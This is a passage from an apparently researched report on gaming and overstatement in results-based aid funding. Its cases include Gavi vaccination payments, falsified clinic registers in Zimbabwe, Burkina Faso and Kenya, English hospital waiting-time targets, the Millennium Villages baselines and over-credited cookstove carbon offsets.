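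### What standardization changes

A standardized metric can make this last problem worse. Its definition is public and stable, so every charity knows in advance what will count and can plan around it for years. A funder could keep its criteria secret or vary them, but then charities would face more risk, and honest ones would not know what to aim for.

A shared definition can also lead to ranking, which exposes the funder to the selection effect, and it applies one vector g to organisations whose work differs. A count of early jobs captures at most 10% of the ideal surplus for the charity with f = (1, 3), but could capture 90% for a job-placement agency with f = (3, 1). The metric suits only the agency, though neither organisation has done anything wrong, and a combined total hides the difference.

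Organisations report most standardized figures themselves, because no funder can visit thousands of them, and this makes the figures easy to falsify. The vaccine fund Gavi, for example, once paid governments for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. Funders may also be reluctant to check. Goodhart observes that authorities who set a target often want to show that it was met, and may tolerate manipulation to do so. An aid minister who has promised parliament a million trained workers has a similar reason not to question a charity's figures.

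Standardization also has a benefit, which is that charities can't pick whichever measure flatters them. If an average charity can choose among ten unrelated indicators on which scores vary only by chance, its best score will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of more than nine in ten charities on that indicator. The charity could truthfully publish that score in its annual report. A fixed metric prevents this kind of selection, even if the metric is mediocre.

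Standards can also make quality easier to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for commercial buildings often penalise late completion, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do. They attribute this to commercial construction being more standardized, which lets the buyer specify and monitor quality, so a builder who hurries cannot easily cut corners. In remodelling, a penalty for lateness would encourage careless work that the owner may not discover for years. But this example depends on the product being standardized, and counting trainees in the same way does not make their courses alike.

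### When a distorted indicator beats none

Defenders of targets can fairly argue that a flawed indicator may be better than nothing. In the simple model, a charity that cares only about money does no work without payment for results, so the surplus is zero. With the best payment, the surplus is 10% of the ideal, or 5% if the charity can falsify records. Some payment is better than none as long as f·g is positive.

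Incentives tied to an indicator can improve performance when the measured task makes up most of the job. Gibbons cites a company that switched its windscreen installers from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new system attracted workers who did well under it. In the early 2000s, the English government set waiting-time targets for hospitals and backed them with sanctions, which the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood nicknamed "targets and terror". The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the London School of Economics, judged that it "worked in England", with waiting times falling "sharply and steadily". Patients want shorter waits, so the indicator was part of the goal, but it didn't measure what happened to other kinds of care.

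This analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the charity cares only about money. Suppose instead that the staff want to help, and would put half the ideal effort into each task for a fixed grant. Their effort is (½, 1½), the value is 5 and the cost is 1¼, so the surplus is 3¾, or 75% of the ideal. A bonus for early job placements that doubles job-search help and leaves teaching unchanged would raise this to 77.5%. But if the extra half-unit of job-search help comes out of teaching, the effort becomes (1, 1) and the surplus drops to 60%, so the bonus does harm even though every placement is real.

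The dispute over targets depends largely on whether the tasks compete for the same time, and on how much good work people would do without a bonus. Gibbons notes that his version of the model leaves out such competition, while Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on it. In their main case, a worker on a fixed wage willingly does a certain amount of work and divides it as the employer asks, but the job is worthless unless some of the effort goes to a task that nobody can measure. Any bonus on the measurable task then draws all the effort to it, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This extreme result holds only if an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Where the tasks help each other, as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach advanced ones, the model favours a larger bonus.

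The model also suggests ways to keep strong targets without the damage. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers who personally care about whatever it measures badly, because it can then reward them strongly for what it measures well. The argument is theoretical and about companies, but many charities already recruit such people. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting the tasks, so that one person does the measurable work for performance pay and another does the rest for a salary. An aid agency could pay a contractor for each latrine while a salaried adviser spends several years helping the local government learn to maintain them. This is close to what Honig recommends.

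## Evidence of gaming in payments for vaccinations, clinic services and school places

Gaming is hard to observe because the people who do it usually also keep the records. Researchers can detect it when they have a second source of data on the same activity, from people who did not gain from the result. Household surveys and patient interviews have provided this check on several programmes that paid for reported results.

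### Payments for vaccinated children

Gavi is an alliance of governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and private donors that began work in 2000 to bring vaccines to the poorest countries. One of its early schemes paid governments $20 for each additional child who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and the governments receiving the money supplied the counts themselves. The indicator itself was sensible. The vaccine works, so counting children with three doses comes close to measuring a health outcome, and a health service that gets families to come back twice is probably reaching them with other care too.

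*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) estimated vaccination coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 using household surveys, in which interviewers ask about the vaccines each child has had. It then tested whether the gap between official and survey coverage changed when Gavi's payments began. The test allowed for worldwide changes over time and for lasting differences between countries, such as how often mothers forget doses. If mothers in one country always forget one dose in ten, official coverage there will always exceed survey coverage, but the forgetting would not make the gap widen in the year the payments start.

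The gap between official reports and surveys did widen. Governments in the 51 countries that received the payments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 per child, the survey estimate would have entitled those governments to about $150 million, but Gavi had paid $290 million. Lim and colleagues found that 39 countries overstated their gains, six of them about fourfold, and that eight understated them. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100 percent when surveys put it nearer 50 percent.

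Gavi's *Immunisation services support ISS update* put the possible overpayment much lower, at $30 million to $40 million in eight countries, though even $30 million is about a tenth of what Gavi had paid out. Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had included two countries that never received a reward, had added start-up grants to the rewards, and had used modelling to fill large gaps in the data. The point about grants is fair, but it affects only the dollar figure, not the count of children. Gavi's own estimate also has a weakness, because its benchmark was the coverage estimates of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, which draw partly on government reports and so may include some of the inflation.

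Surveys also contain errors. Ruth Levine's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (Center for Global Development, 2008) pointed out that mothers forget doses, while clinics record injections they never gave or vaccinate the same child twice during a campaign. She concluded that the truth usually lies between the surveys and the clinic records. A colleague's harsher critique of the statistics, *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (Center for Global Development, 2008), noted that mothers' answers were only about 70 percent consistent between surveys. It added that eight countries under-reported their vaccinations, which is hard to explain if officials were cheating for money, and that they may simply have had poor data.

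He was right that a lot of the discrepancy must be plain error. But plain errors should roughly cancel out, and 39 countries against eight is very lopsided. Mothers' faulty memories do not explain it well either, since forgetting lowers measured coverage in every survey and should have much less effect on the increase between surveys. Lim was cautious about motives. In the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), he mentioned incomplete records and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets, and said that the clear finding was the timing.

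Later work supports a smaller effect. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* reports that Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman studied 41 African countries and found that the payments led to coverage being overestimated by about 5 percent. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, reasoned that if the payments caused the inflation, it should be larger for the vaccine that earned them. They matched 71 surveys with official figures for 2009 to 2013 and found a median gap of 27 percentage points for the vaccine that Gavi had paid for, against 26 to 30 points for the others.

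This is real counter-evidence, but it comes from later years, and Gavi had dropped the scheme by 2014. A health worker who invents a child's visit might also record several vaccines, not just one. Still, the similar gaps across vaccines do suggest a shared cause, such as errors in population estimates. Official coverage is the number of doses divided by the estimated number of children, so if a ministry underestimates the number of children, reported coverage will be too high for every vaccine even if nobody has lied.

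Over-reporting existed before the payments and continued after they ended. Crabb's *Developing countries overstate vaccination coverage* describes a comparison of official reports from 45 countries with 67 household surveys, which found overstatement in the 1990s. In 1999 the WHO and UNICEF lowered low-income countries' figures by less than one percentage point on average, but by 2017 they were lowering them by six. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* suggests a few possible reasons but acknowledges that the cause isn't really known. Paying by the child probably made an existing bias worse, by an amount that researchers still dispute.

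Gavi's money may still have done good. Even by the surveys' count, 7.4 million more children received the vaccine than before, though many of them might have received it anyway. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) compared countries just below and just above the income limit for Gavi's support. It found no gain for cheap, established vaccines, because the aid displaced other spending, but large gains for some newer and more expensive ones. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared trends in 51 recipient countries with trends elsewhere and estimated that support raised coverage of the diphtheria vaccine by about 12 percentage points. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because the first applies only to the better-off recipients, those near the income limit. Both evaluate Gavi's support as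 a whole, so neither isolates the effect of the $20.

Gavi later required countries applying for performance payments to arrange independent checks of their records and two household surveys every five years, and to explain any discrepancy above 5 percent, according to the Center for Global Development's *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (2014).

### Pupils after the end of school fees

Schools in several African countries faced a similar incentive once governments abolished fees and began to pay a grant for each enrolled pupil. Each name on the register now brought in money, so a head teacher could gain by reporting a child who was not there, which had not been true under the old system.

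Sandefur and Glassman compared official school enrolment with 46 household surveys in 21 African countries. Enrolment grew by about 3 percentage points more in the official data than in the surveys, a bias they did not find outside Africa. The gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished school fees, and it grew by roughly 10 more afterwards.

Kenya is one of the clearest cases. It ended fees for public primary schools in 2003, and official enrolment rose, but a Center for Global Development comparison found that enrolment stayed flat in two independent surveys. *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?*, by Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, also found no net rise in public enrolment. Poorer children entered the free schools, while some better-off families responded by moving their children to private ones.

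Some of the extra pupils may have been real children who registered in January and had left by June. Parents would know that a child had left, even if the school had not updated its register. But this would have affected the figures just as much before the grants, when the gap was small.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015) argue in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* that governments misreported vaccinations to foreign donors, while schools misreported enrolment to their own governments. The schools' misreporting is arguably worse for the country, because the education ministry uses the false figures to plan for teachers and textbooks.

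### Tracing patients in Zimbabwe

Someone has to find the patient to check whether a particular record is false, because national totals cannot show this. The most detailed account of such an attempt comes from a circumcision programme in Zimbabwe. Randomized trials had shown that circumcision cuts a man's risk of catching HIV from women by up to 60 percent. From 2016 to 2019, the charity Population Services International performed circumcisions with money from the Gates Foundation. The charity and its clinic staff earned a payment for each one, and the charity and its recruiters earned more for patients aged 15 to 29.

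*A results to action framework for community verification* (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of verification. Checkers first examined 36,877 clinic records and found that 94 percent were sufficiently complete, with a name, address, date, consent and signature. They then tried to interview a random sample of the patients named in the complete records, who had to confirm that they had had the operation and give a plausible date, district and method.

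| Result of the search | Patients | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed all details | 1,668 | 45% |
| Had the operation, but a detail did not match | 191 | 5% |
| Said they never had the operation | 151 | 4% |
| Known locally, but away, moved or dead | 250 | 7% |
| Unknown in the community | 1,301 | 35% |
| Other, including lost interviews | 115 | 3% |

Altogether the checkers interviewed 55 percent of the sample, and 17 percent of those interviewed did not match their records. If every untraced patient was real and every mismatched detail was a lapse of memory, only 4 percent of the records were wrong. If none of the untraced patients existed or had the operation, about 49 percent were wrong. Clinics with tidy paperwork did no better in the interviews than clinics with untidy paperwork (the correlation was −0.03), so the 94 percent does not help narrow this range.

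Many patients were untraceable for innocent reasons. Nearly half of the checkers said that patients had admitted giving false names or addresses, because of stigma or a wish for privacy. Some schoolboys whose parents had refused consent signed the forms themselves under invented names. Other records gave only the name of a large village or school. Among the 151 who denied having the operation, a common story was that they had signed up and then changed their minds after staff had filled in most of the form.

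Other findings are harder to excuse. Checkers saw the same signature on several consent forms, and addresses in a district where the houses had been demolished. Three checkers arrived to find nurses filling in circumcision records with no patients present. On average, the checkers had expected village leaders not to recognise about 15 percent of names, but the leaders did not recognise 35 percent. Most checkers suspected that staff had invented some data but had no hard evidence, and three did not suspect this.

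Higher payments were associated with more missing patients. Gorman, Arce and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, analysed 2,565 of the sampled records and compared patients by age. The odds that checkers failed to interview a patient were 2.92 times as high for ages 15 to 29, which brought higher payments, as for boys under 15. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure for over-reporting too. For over-reporting, meaning that a patient was interviewed but could not plausibly confirm the record, the full results give an odds ratio of 2.21 (95 percent confidence interval 1.49 to 3.26).

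The odds ratio of 2.92 can also make the difference seem larger than it is. Based on the paper's published shares, checkers failed to interview about 54 percent of the selected patients aged 15 to 29, which is 1.7 times the share for the younger boys, about 31 percent.

Age itself may account for much of that difference. Young men travel for work, and they may care more than boys about keeping the operation private. Patients aged 30 and over, who earned the recruiters only the lower rate, were also harder to find than boys, with an odds ratio of 2.09. The mismatches between interviews and records fit the payment explanation better. Interviewed patients aged 30 and over were hardly more likely than boys to contradict their records (the odds ratio was 1.15), although they made up only about 4 percent of the sample, so the estimate is imprecise. The tracing failures are therefore weak evidence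 of fabrication, and the contradictions among the better-paid ages are somewhat stronger evidence.

Checking seems to have had some effect, as the odds of over-reporting were 61 percent lower in the second round of verification than in the first. Staff may have become more honest or just more careful. In the analysis of only records with no missing data, however, second-round patients were also harder to trace, so some false records may have become more difficult to detect.

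### Clinics in Burkina Faso and Kenya

Unlike the checkers in Zimbabwe, who arrived months after the event, researchers in Burkina Faso watched staff falsify the records. Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde (2020), in *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing*, studied six rural clinics that earned a fee for each service and a bonus for quality. They held 101 interviews and 258 observation sessions, and the lead author lived at the clinics. Staff at all six falsified medical registers, often openly and for hours at a time. One birth attendant sat at home and charted the progress of births that had finished days earlier, including one she had not attended.

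The monthly audits missed most of the gaming, because auditors counted the entries in the same registers that staff had altered. For HIV tests, officials could also check the country's stock of testing chemicals. They found that clinics had reported more tests than the stock allowed, and cut the fee.

Some false entries were made for patients who had received proper care. A midwife told the researchers that she had measured blood pressure every two hours during 30 births and received a score of zero, because the form required every four hours. She had scored 100 percent ever since. When a woman who could not read came for her check-up a few days early, staff treated her and recorded the date the rules required. The study covered only six clinics in two districts, so it cannot show how common these practices were nationally, and it had no clinics without the payments for comparison. It does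 show that a rise in an official figure can come almost entirely from paperwork. The programme's managers presented the growing use of one child-illness protocol as a main success, but in at least three of the clinics staff filled in its register after the children had gone home.

In Kenya, most of the reported circumcisions were real, but clinics used improper methods to meet their targets. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, set annual circumcision targets for the organisations it funded. Gilbertson, Ongili and colleagues (2019), in *Voluntary medical male circumcision for HIV prevention among adolescents in Kenya*, interviewed 29 people involved and observed 14 clinics. At ten of the clinics, they found evidence that boys below the minimum age of ten were being recruited. One recruiter, who expected about $108 for meeting his target, paid boys up to about a dollar to bring their friends.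 Under pressure to meet targets, staff skipped medical histories and check-ups after surgery, and filled in the forms as if they had done them.

About 60 percent of the 227,272 circumcisions that PEPFAR funded in Kenya in the year to September 2017 were on boys aged 10 to 14. There is a health case for operating before boys become sexually active, but schools are also the easiest place to recruit. An audit that counted operations would have found little wrong. At least in the headline figure, the problem is more distortion than falsification, as with the charity in the multitask model that neglects whatever its funder does not measure. The study could not determine whether rushed surgery caused more complications, and several organisations refused to let the researchers observe their clinics. Staff also said that the targets made them work hard, and one supervisor called the targets "the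 engine".

### Trials of paying clinics for results

Clinics that falsify their registers may still have made real gains, since the same payment can lead a nurse both to see more patients and to invent a few. Trials can separate real gains from invented ones by measuring results through household surveys. *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment to primary health-care providers for performance* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2011) compared 80 clinics that received payments for results with 86 that continued under the old system. The government raised the comparison clinics' budgets by the average amount that the others earned, so the trial tested the incentive rather than the extra money.

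After 23 months, births in clinics had risen by 23 percent relative to the comparison group, and preventive visits by children under two had risen by 56 percent. The payments had no detectable effect on the share of children with all their vaccinations or of women who completed four prenatal visits. The effects were largest where the fee was high and the service took little effort. Clinics earned far more for a birth than for a prenatal visit, and persuading a woman already in a nurse's care to give birth at the clinic is easier than getting a family to return repeatedly. The increases were real improvements in what clinics did, although Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues note that other studies in Rwanda found staff distorting information under the same kind of scheme.

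*Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) reports a Nigerian trial that randomly assigned 52 districts to either payment for results or plain grants. Clinics in both groups could decide how to spend their money and received the same supervision. Those paid for results received twice as much money, and their share of births at clinics was 10 points higher. On nearly everything else, including the quality of care that observers recorded, the clinics with plain grants did as well, and their vaccination rates may have been slightly higher. Both groups did better than ordinary Nigerian clinics.

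The World Bank, which had been a main sponsor of these schemes, came to much the same view in its own assessment, *Improving Effective Coverage in Health* (de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues, 2022). The report drew on evaluations in several African countries and found that payment for results usually worked better than doing nothing but seldom clearly better than giving clinics money without conditions. This modest endorsement counts equally against the claims that incentives ruin health care and that incentives were what clinics lacked.

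### Hospital waiting times in England

The strongest evidence in favor of targets comes from a rich country, England. Around 2000, patients there often waited more than a year for routine surgery and many hours in emergency departments. From 2001 the government gave each hospital a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on waiting-time targets, and managers of the worst-rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent in the spring of 2004.

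Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. In about a third of ambulance services, inspectors found that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under an eight-minute target. Hospitals had a target to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start. For the year to March 2005, most hospitals reported dealing with at least 96 percent of emergency patients within four hours, as the target required, but in an independent survey only 77 percent of patients said they had been there for four hours or less. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, though probably not by enough to account for the whole gap.

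Some of the improvement was nevertheless real. Scotland had a similar health service but did not adopt the English system of sanctions, so it provides a baseline. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that long waits for surgery fell in England relative to Scotland. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by the same researchers, looked for the damage that the multitask model predicts. It found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care, or that patients left hospital in worse health. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) ran similar checks on the four-hour target in emergency departments, and also found large improvements and no evidence of the distortions it tested for.

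These are tests of averages, which can hide a small group that did badly. The target at Bristol Eye Hospital covered only new patients, so managers postponed follow-up appointments to make room for them. A senior doctor there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) comes closest to measuring impact. It uses the bunching of patients just before the four-hour limit to estimate what doctors would have done without the limit. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced deaths among them by about 14 percent. It also led doctors to admit more people to hospital, some of them probably only to meet the target. The response to the target is obvious in the records, and an auditor might well call it gaming, but the patients still benefited.

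### Where targets worked

English hospitals and ambulance services manipulated their figures too, so honest reporting does not explain why some schemes succeeded and others failed. The schemes differed in how much easier it was to fake a result than to produce one. A clinic in Burkina Faso could invent a consultation by writing it down, but a real one required a patient who was willing to come. Zimbabwean recruiters needed young men to agree to surgery. Hospital managers in England already had the patients, and their budgets were growing quickly, so they could hire staff and reorganise departments. They could also alter the figures slightly, but they could not hide full corridors for long from the people standing in them.

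A shorter wait was also part of the goal itself, whereas a circumcision reduces HIV only if the right people have it, and a completed chart helps only if someone used it during the birth. Vaccination doesn't fit this explanation well, since giving a child three doses is nearly as good an indicator as a shorter wait, and governments over-reported doses anyway. The weakness there was in the counting, because Gavi was paying for reports from thousands of clinics it could not see, and families had no reason to know what their government had claimed about them.

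The comparison is only suggestive. Researchers in Burkina Faso were looking for unintended effects, while those in England had good hospital data and a neighbouring country for comparison, so the two groups were likely to find different things. English targets also relied on sanctions against managers, not payments per patient, and nobody tested them against the same budget without targets. The Nigerian trial did compare payments for results with unconditional grants. If it had included only clinics paid for results and ordinary clinics, readers would have credited the payments with gains that the grants produced for half the money.

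## Overstated claims about what would have happened anyway

A funder whose grantees game their counts might decide to pay for impact instead, but any figure for impact depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. An organisation can report every outcome truthfully and still exaggerate its impact by assuming that little would have improved without its work.

### The Millennium Villages

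The economist Jeffrey Sachs launched the Millennium Villages Project in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004 to show that people in the poorest rural areas could escape extreme poverty within five years if they received enough help at once. The project grew to 14 clusters of villages in ten African countries. It supplied fertiliser, bed nets, schools, clinics and roads for about $150 per villager per year, roughly the average villager's income. In June 2010 it published three-year results for five sites. It compared conditions at each site with those before the project, and listed the most striking changes as "biggest impacts".

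One of these was a fourfold rise in mobile phone ownership in Sauri, from 10 percent of households in 2005 to 40 percent in 2008. Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?*, checked such claims against household surveys of the surrounding regions. In the rural part of Nyanza, the province around Sauri, phone ownership rose from 4 percent in 2003 to 53 percent in 2008. A straight line between those two surveys puts it at 23.6 percent in 2005. Over the project's three years, the changes were therefore

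Sauri: 40 − 10 = 30 points

Rural Nyanza: 53 − 23.6 = 29.4 points

The estimated impact is the difference, about half a point, which is effectively zero. If phone ownership in the province sped up over time instead of following a straight line, Sauri actually fell behind. The same method gave very different corrections for other indicators:

| Indicator | Change in Sauri (points) | Change relative to rural Nyanza (points) |
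|---|---|---|
| Households with a mobile phone | +30 | 0 |
| Children under five sleeping under a treated bed net | +52 | +21 |
| One-year-olds vaccinated against measles | +31 | +12 |
| Adults tested for HIV in the past year | +44 | +28 |
| Children under two who are stunted | −24 | −22 |
| Births with a skilled attendant | −5 | −12 |

Correcting for what would have happened anyway removes more than half of the gain in bed nets and leaves almost all of the fall in stunting (being very short for one's age, usually from poor nutrition). The corrections are also large in Ghana but smaller in Nigeria.

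Sachs and a colleague, Prabhjot Singh, rejected the comparison in a reply quoted in *How successful are millenium villages as crucibles for experimentation on development?* (2011). "With communities, there are no true controls," they wrote, because life changes everywhere. Life does change everywhere, but that is the main reason not to use a before-and-after comparison. A better objection would have been that Sauri was not typical of Nyanza. The project chose sites partly for their local political support, and Sauri had unusually high maize yields before it started. Clemens and Demombynes accepted that their own estimates were not rigorous either, and said the project's design had made a rigorous evaluation impossible.

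The original claim may have been an honest mistake, since before-and-after comparisons are common in aid reports, but repeating it is harder to excuse. In *Millennium Villages Project continues to systematically overstate its effects* (2011), Clemens and Demombynes reported that the project had again listed Sauri's phones among its achievements on its blog, months after they had discussed the regional trend with its leaders. However, in 2012 the project's researchers withdrew a comparison of child deaths in the villages with national rural trends, because the two covered different years.

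In the final evaluation, *The Millennium Villages Project*, Mitchell, Gelman, Sachs and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the 2010 report had mistakenly called before-and-after differences impacts. They selected comparison villages, usually five, in each of ten countries, matched them to the project's villages on characteristics such as climate, population density and distance from a city, and surveyed both groups in 2015. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes and significantly worse on none. For every 1,000 live births, 62 children in the project villages died before the age of five, compared with 85 in the comparison villages. But 60 percent of people in both groups were below the poverty line, and phone ownership was 72 percent in the project villages and 69 percent in the comparison villages, a difference that could be chance. The project had met about a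 third of its targets.

The project had a respectable record in health and farming but failed on its original promise to end extreme poverty. Even the successes are uncertain, because nobody had collected data in the comparison villages before 2015. The three countries with the least information for matching villages also had the largest estimated effects, which may mean that the comparison villages there were worse off from the start. Collecting the data early was feasible, since a separate evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of the SADA Millennium Villages Project in Northern Ghana* (Barnett, Masset and colleagues, 2018), included areas outside the project from the beginning.

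An impact estimate also depends on when it is made, because the comparison group keeps changing after funding ends. Clemens and Demombynes cite a similar five-year programme in southwest China that covered 1,800 villages. When it ended, incomes there had grown faster than in comparison villages, but five years later the average comparison village had caught up.

### How a stove becomes a carbon credit

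In carbon markets, the product for sale is an estimate of impact. A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company can buy the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions.

Projects that distribute efficient cookstoves are among the fastest-growing sources of carbon credits, and had generated about 79 million by May 2023. Developers also promote the projects' social impact, because cooking on smoky fuels contributes to 2 to 3 million early deaths a year. *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) reports that most of these stoves still burn wood or charcoal and do not cut smoke enough to meaningfully reduce disease. About 4 percent of the projects distributed only stoves and fuels that meet the World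 Health Organization's definition of clean.

Nobody can measure the smoke that a stove prevented, so a developer calculates it. The example below applies a slightly simplified version of a common method to an invented project with 10,000 stoves. Each line multiplies the result of the line before it.

| Step | Generous assumptions | Cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves distributed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
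| Share of stoves in use | 86% | 58% |
| Share of meals cooked on them | 98% | 52% |
| Wood a household would have burned in a year | 2.5 tonnes | 2.5 tonnes |
| Share of that wood saved | 67% | 50% |
| Share of the saved wood that would not have regrown | 90% | 30% |
| Carbon dioxide per tonne of wood | 1.75 tonnes | 1.75 tonnes |
| **Tonnes avoided per year** | **about 22,100** | **about 1,980** |

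The calculation includes a regrowth step because a new tree reabsorbs the carbon that the old one released, so a project should earn credit only for wood that would not have grown back. Each assumption in the generous column is at most three times its cautious counterpart, but the differences multiply, so the final figure is 11 times as high.

The figures for stoves in use and meals cooked are averages from Gill-Wiehl and colleagues. The generous ones come from projects' own reports, and the cautious ones from independent field studies of similar stoves. Projects usually rely on short surveys. Under one widely used method, they ask households whether they used the new stove in the past week or month and count a "yes" as full use for the next year or two, with a discount if the household also reports using the old stove. The interviewers work for the developer, and people tend to give the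 answer they think an interviewer wants.

The share of wood saved depends on how wasteful the old stove was. If the new stove turns 30 percent of the wood's energy into useful heat and the old one 10 percent, the household saves two-thirds of its wood. A UN panel raised the standard assumption for old wood stoves from 10 to 15 percent in 2022, which lowers the calculated saving to half. Developers also tend to test new stoves in laboratories, where the stoves perform better than in kitchens. Households may cook more once cooking takes less fuel, and projects that don't weigh the fuel miss this.

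The regrowth figures in the table are invented, but the gap between them is typical. On average, projects assumed a share three times the best independent estimates for their areas.

### Re-estimating the savings

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the emissions savings of 51 stove projects in 25 countries, which had produced 40 percent of all credits issued under the main stove methods. They replaced doubtful assumptions with values from published research and repeated the calculation many times, drawing each value from its plausible range. The projects had received 26.7 million credits but saved an estimated 2.9 million tonnes, so they were over-credited by a factor of 9.2 (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5).

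The largest single source of excess was the assumed share of wood that does not regrow, which by itself inflated credits 1.7 times. Other assumptions worked against the developers. Some UN methods calculate emissions as if households would otherwise burn a fossil fuel, which releases less carbon dioxide than wood. Assumptions of this sort alone would have given the projects only 0.6 times the credits they deserved.

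No one visited the 51 projects' kitchens for this study, so a well-run project could have had higher stove use than the field studies suggest. The estimate also doesn't account for households that might have bought a better stove anyway, which would make the excess larger. Still, the estimate would have to be very far off for the credits to be sound. Projects that metered fuel or tracked its sales were over-credited much less, by 1.5 times, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4 that includes accurate crediting. There were only three such projects. Even they had to estimate what a household would have burned without the project, because meters record only what it burns now.

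*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects with 51 studies of similar work that had earned no credits. All the studies used experiments or careful comparison groups. The projects accounted for about a fifth of all credits issued, and an estimated less than 16 percent of their credits represented real reductions. The share was 11 percent for cookstoves, 25 percent for protecting forests, and 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste. The baseline for HFC-23 is unusually easy to estimate because a plant can measure the gas it destroys, and its owners would have little reason to destroy it without payment. The cookstove figure is almost exactly what a 9.2-fold excess implies, so it probably doesn't count as independent confirmation.

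### Replies and new rules

Some people who work on stoves agreed that many projects were over-credited and that the methods needed urgent improvement. Christa Roth, Omar Masera and two colleagues, one of them a director of a stove company, said so in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (2024), but they objected to the recommendation that carbon markets fund only the cleanest stoves. Those stoves often need gas, ethanol or pellets, which the poorest households can't afford to keep buying. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues see that cost as a reason to spend carbon money on clean fuel.

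Efficient stoves can save a lot of fuel, although the economists Berkouwer and Dean acknowledge that stove projects often disappoint. In their earlier experiment with about 1,000 households in Nairobi, an efficient charcoal stove cut spending on charcoal by 39 percent, as engineers had predicted. Carbon finance has also made such stoves affordable for millions of low-income African households, according to ABC News' *Carbon credit financing emerges as Africa's biggest bet for expanding clean cooking* (2026). A family can benefit from a stove even if its credits are badly inflated, but those credits do harm when a buyer uses them to justify emissions that have not been offset.

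The rules have tightened since. In 2025 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body that awards a quality label to credits, approved only a few newer stove methods. The UN's new market under the Paris Agreement also has stricter rules than its old one. In February 2026 the UN approved the new market's first credits, from a South Korean foundation's stove project in Myanmar, a country in civil war.

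Better formulas are of limited use if nobody can safely check whether people are cooking on the stoves. According to The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026), fighting has at times forced the project's auditors to rely on a handful of Zoom interviews. The foundation says that its local staff monitor the stoves well and that the UN approved remote audits. The project has issued credits for nearly 650,000 tonnes, mostly to South Korean companies. In February 2027, the UN body that supervises the market will consider complaints about the project, including its work with the military-led government.

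### Why inflated baselines last

Checkers can test a count by looking for what was counted. In Zimbabwe, they could go to a village and ask for the man named in a clinic's record. But no one can observe how a household would have cooked without its new stove, so an auditor can only judge whether the assumptions about it are reasonable, usually against rules that allow a range of them.

The people involved also have little reason to press for a lower figure. Gavi lost money when governments over-reported vaccinations, but a company that buys inflated credits still gets the right number of certificates, usually at a low price, and can report that it has offset its emissions. Developers choose and pay the auditors who verify their projects. The harm falls on people affected by climate change, who take no part in the sale. Some buyers worry about lawsuits and their reputations and pay rating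 companies to assess credits, but this is a weaker check than a payer who is losing money.

Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. If the hypothetical project costs $100,000 a year, a developer using the generous assumptions can cover it by selling credits at about $4.50 each, while one using the cautious assumptions would need about $50. Few buyers will pay ten times as much for a certificate that looks the same.

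Even if every developer were honest, the selection effect that makes top-ranked charities look better than they are would also inflate credits. Developers whose estimates happen to be too high will expect a profit and go ahead, while those whose estimates are too low will not.

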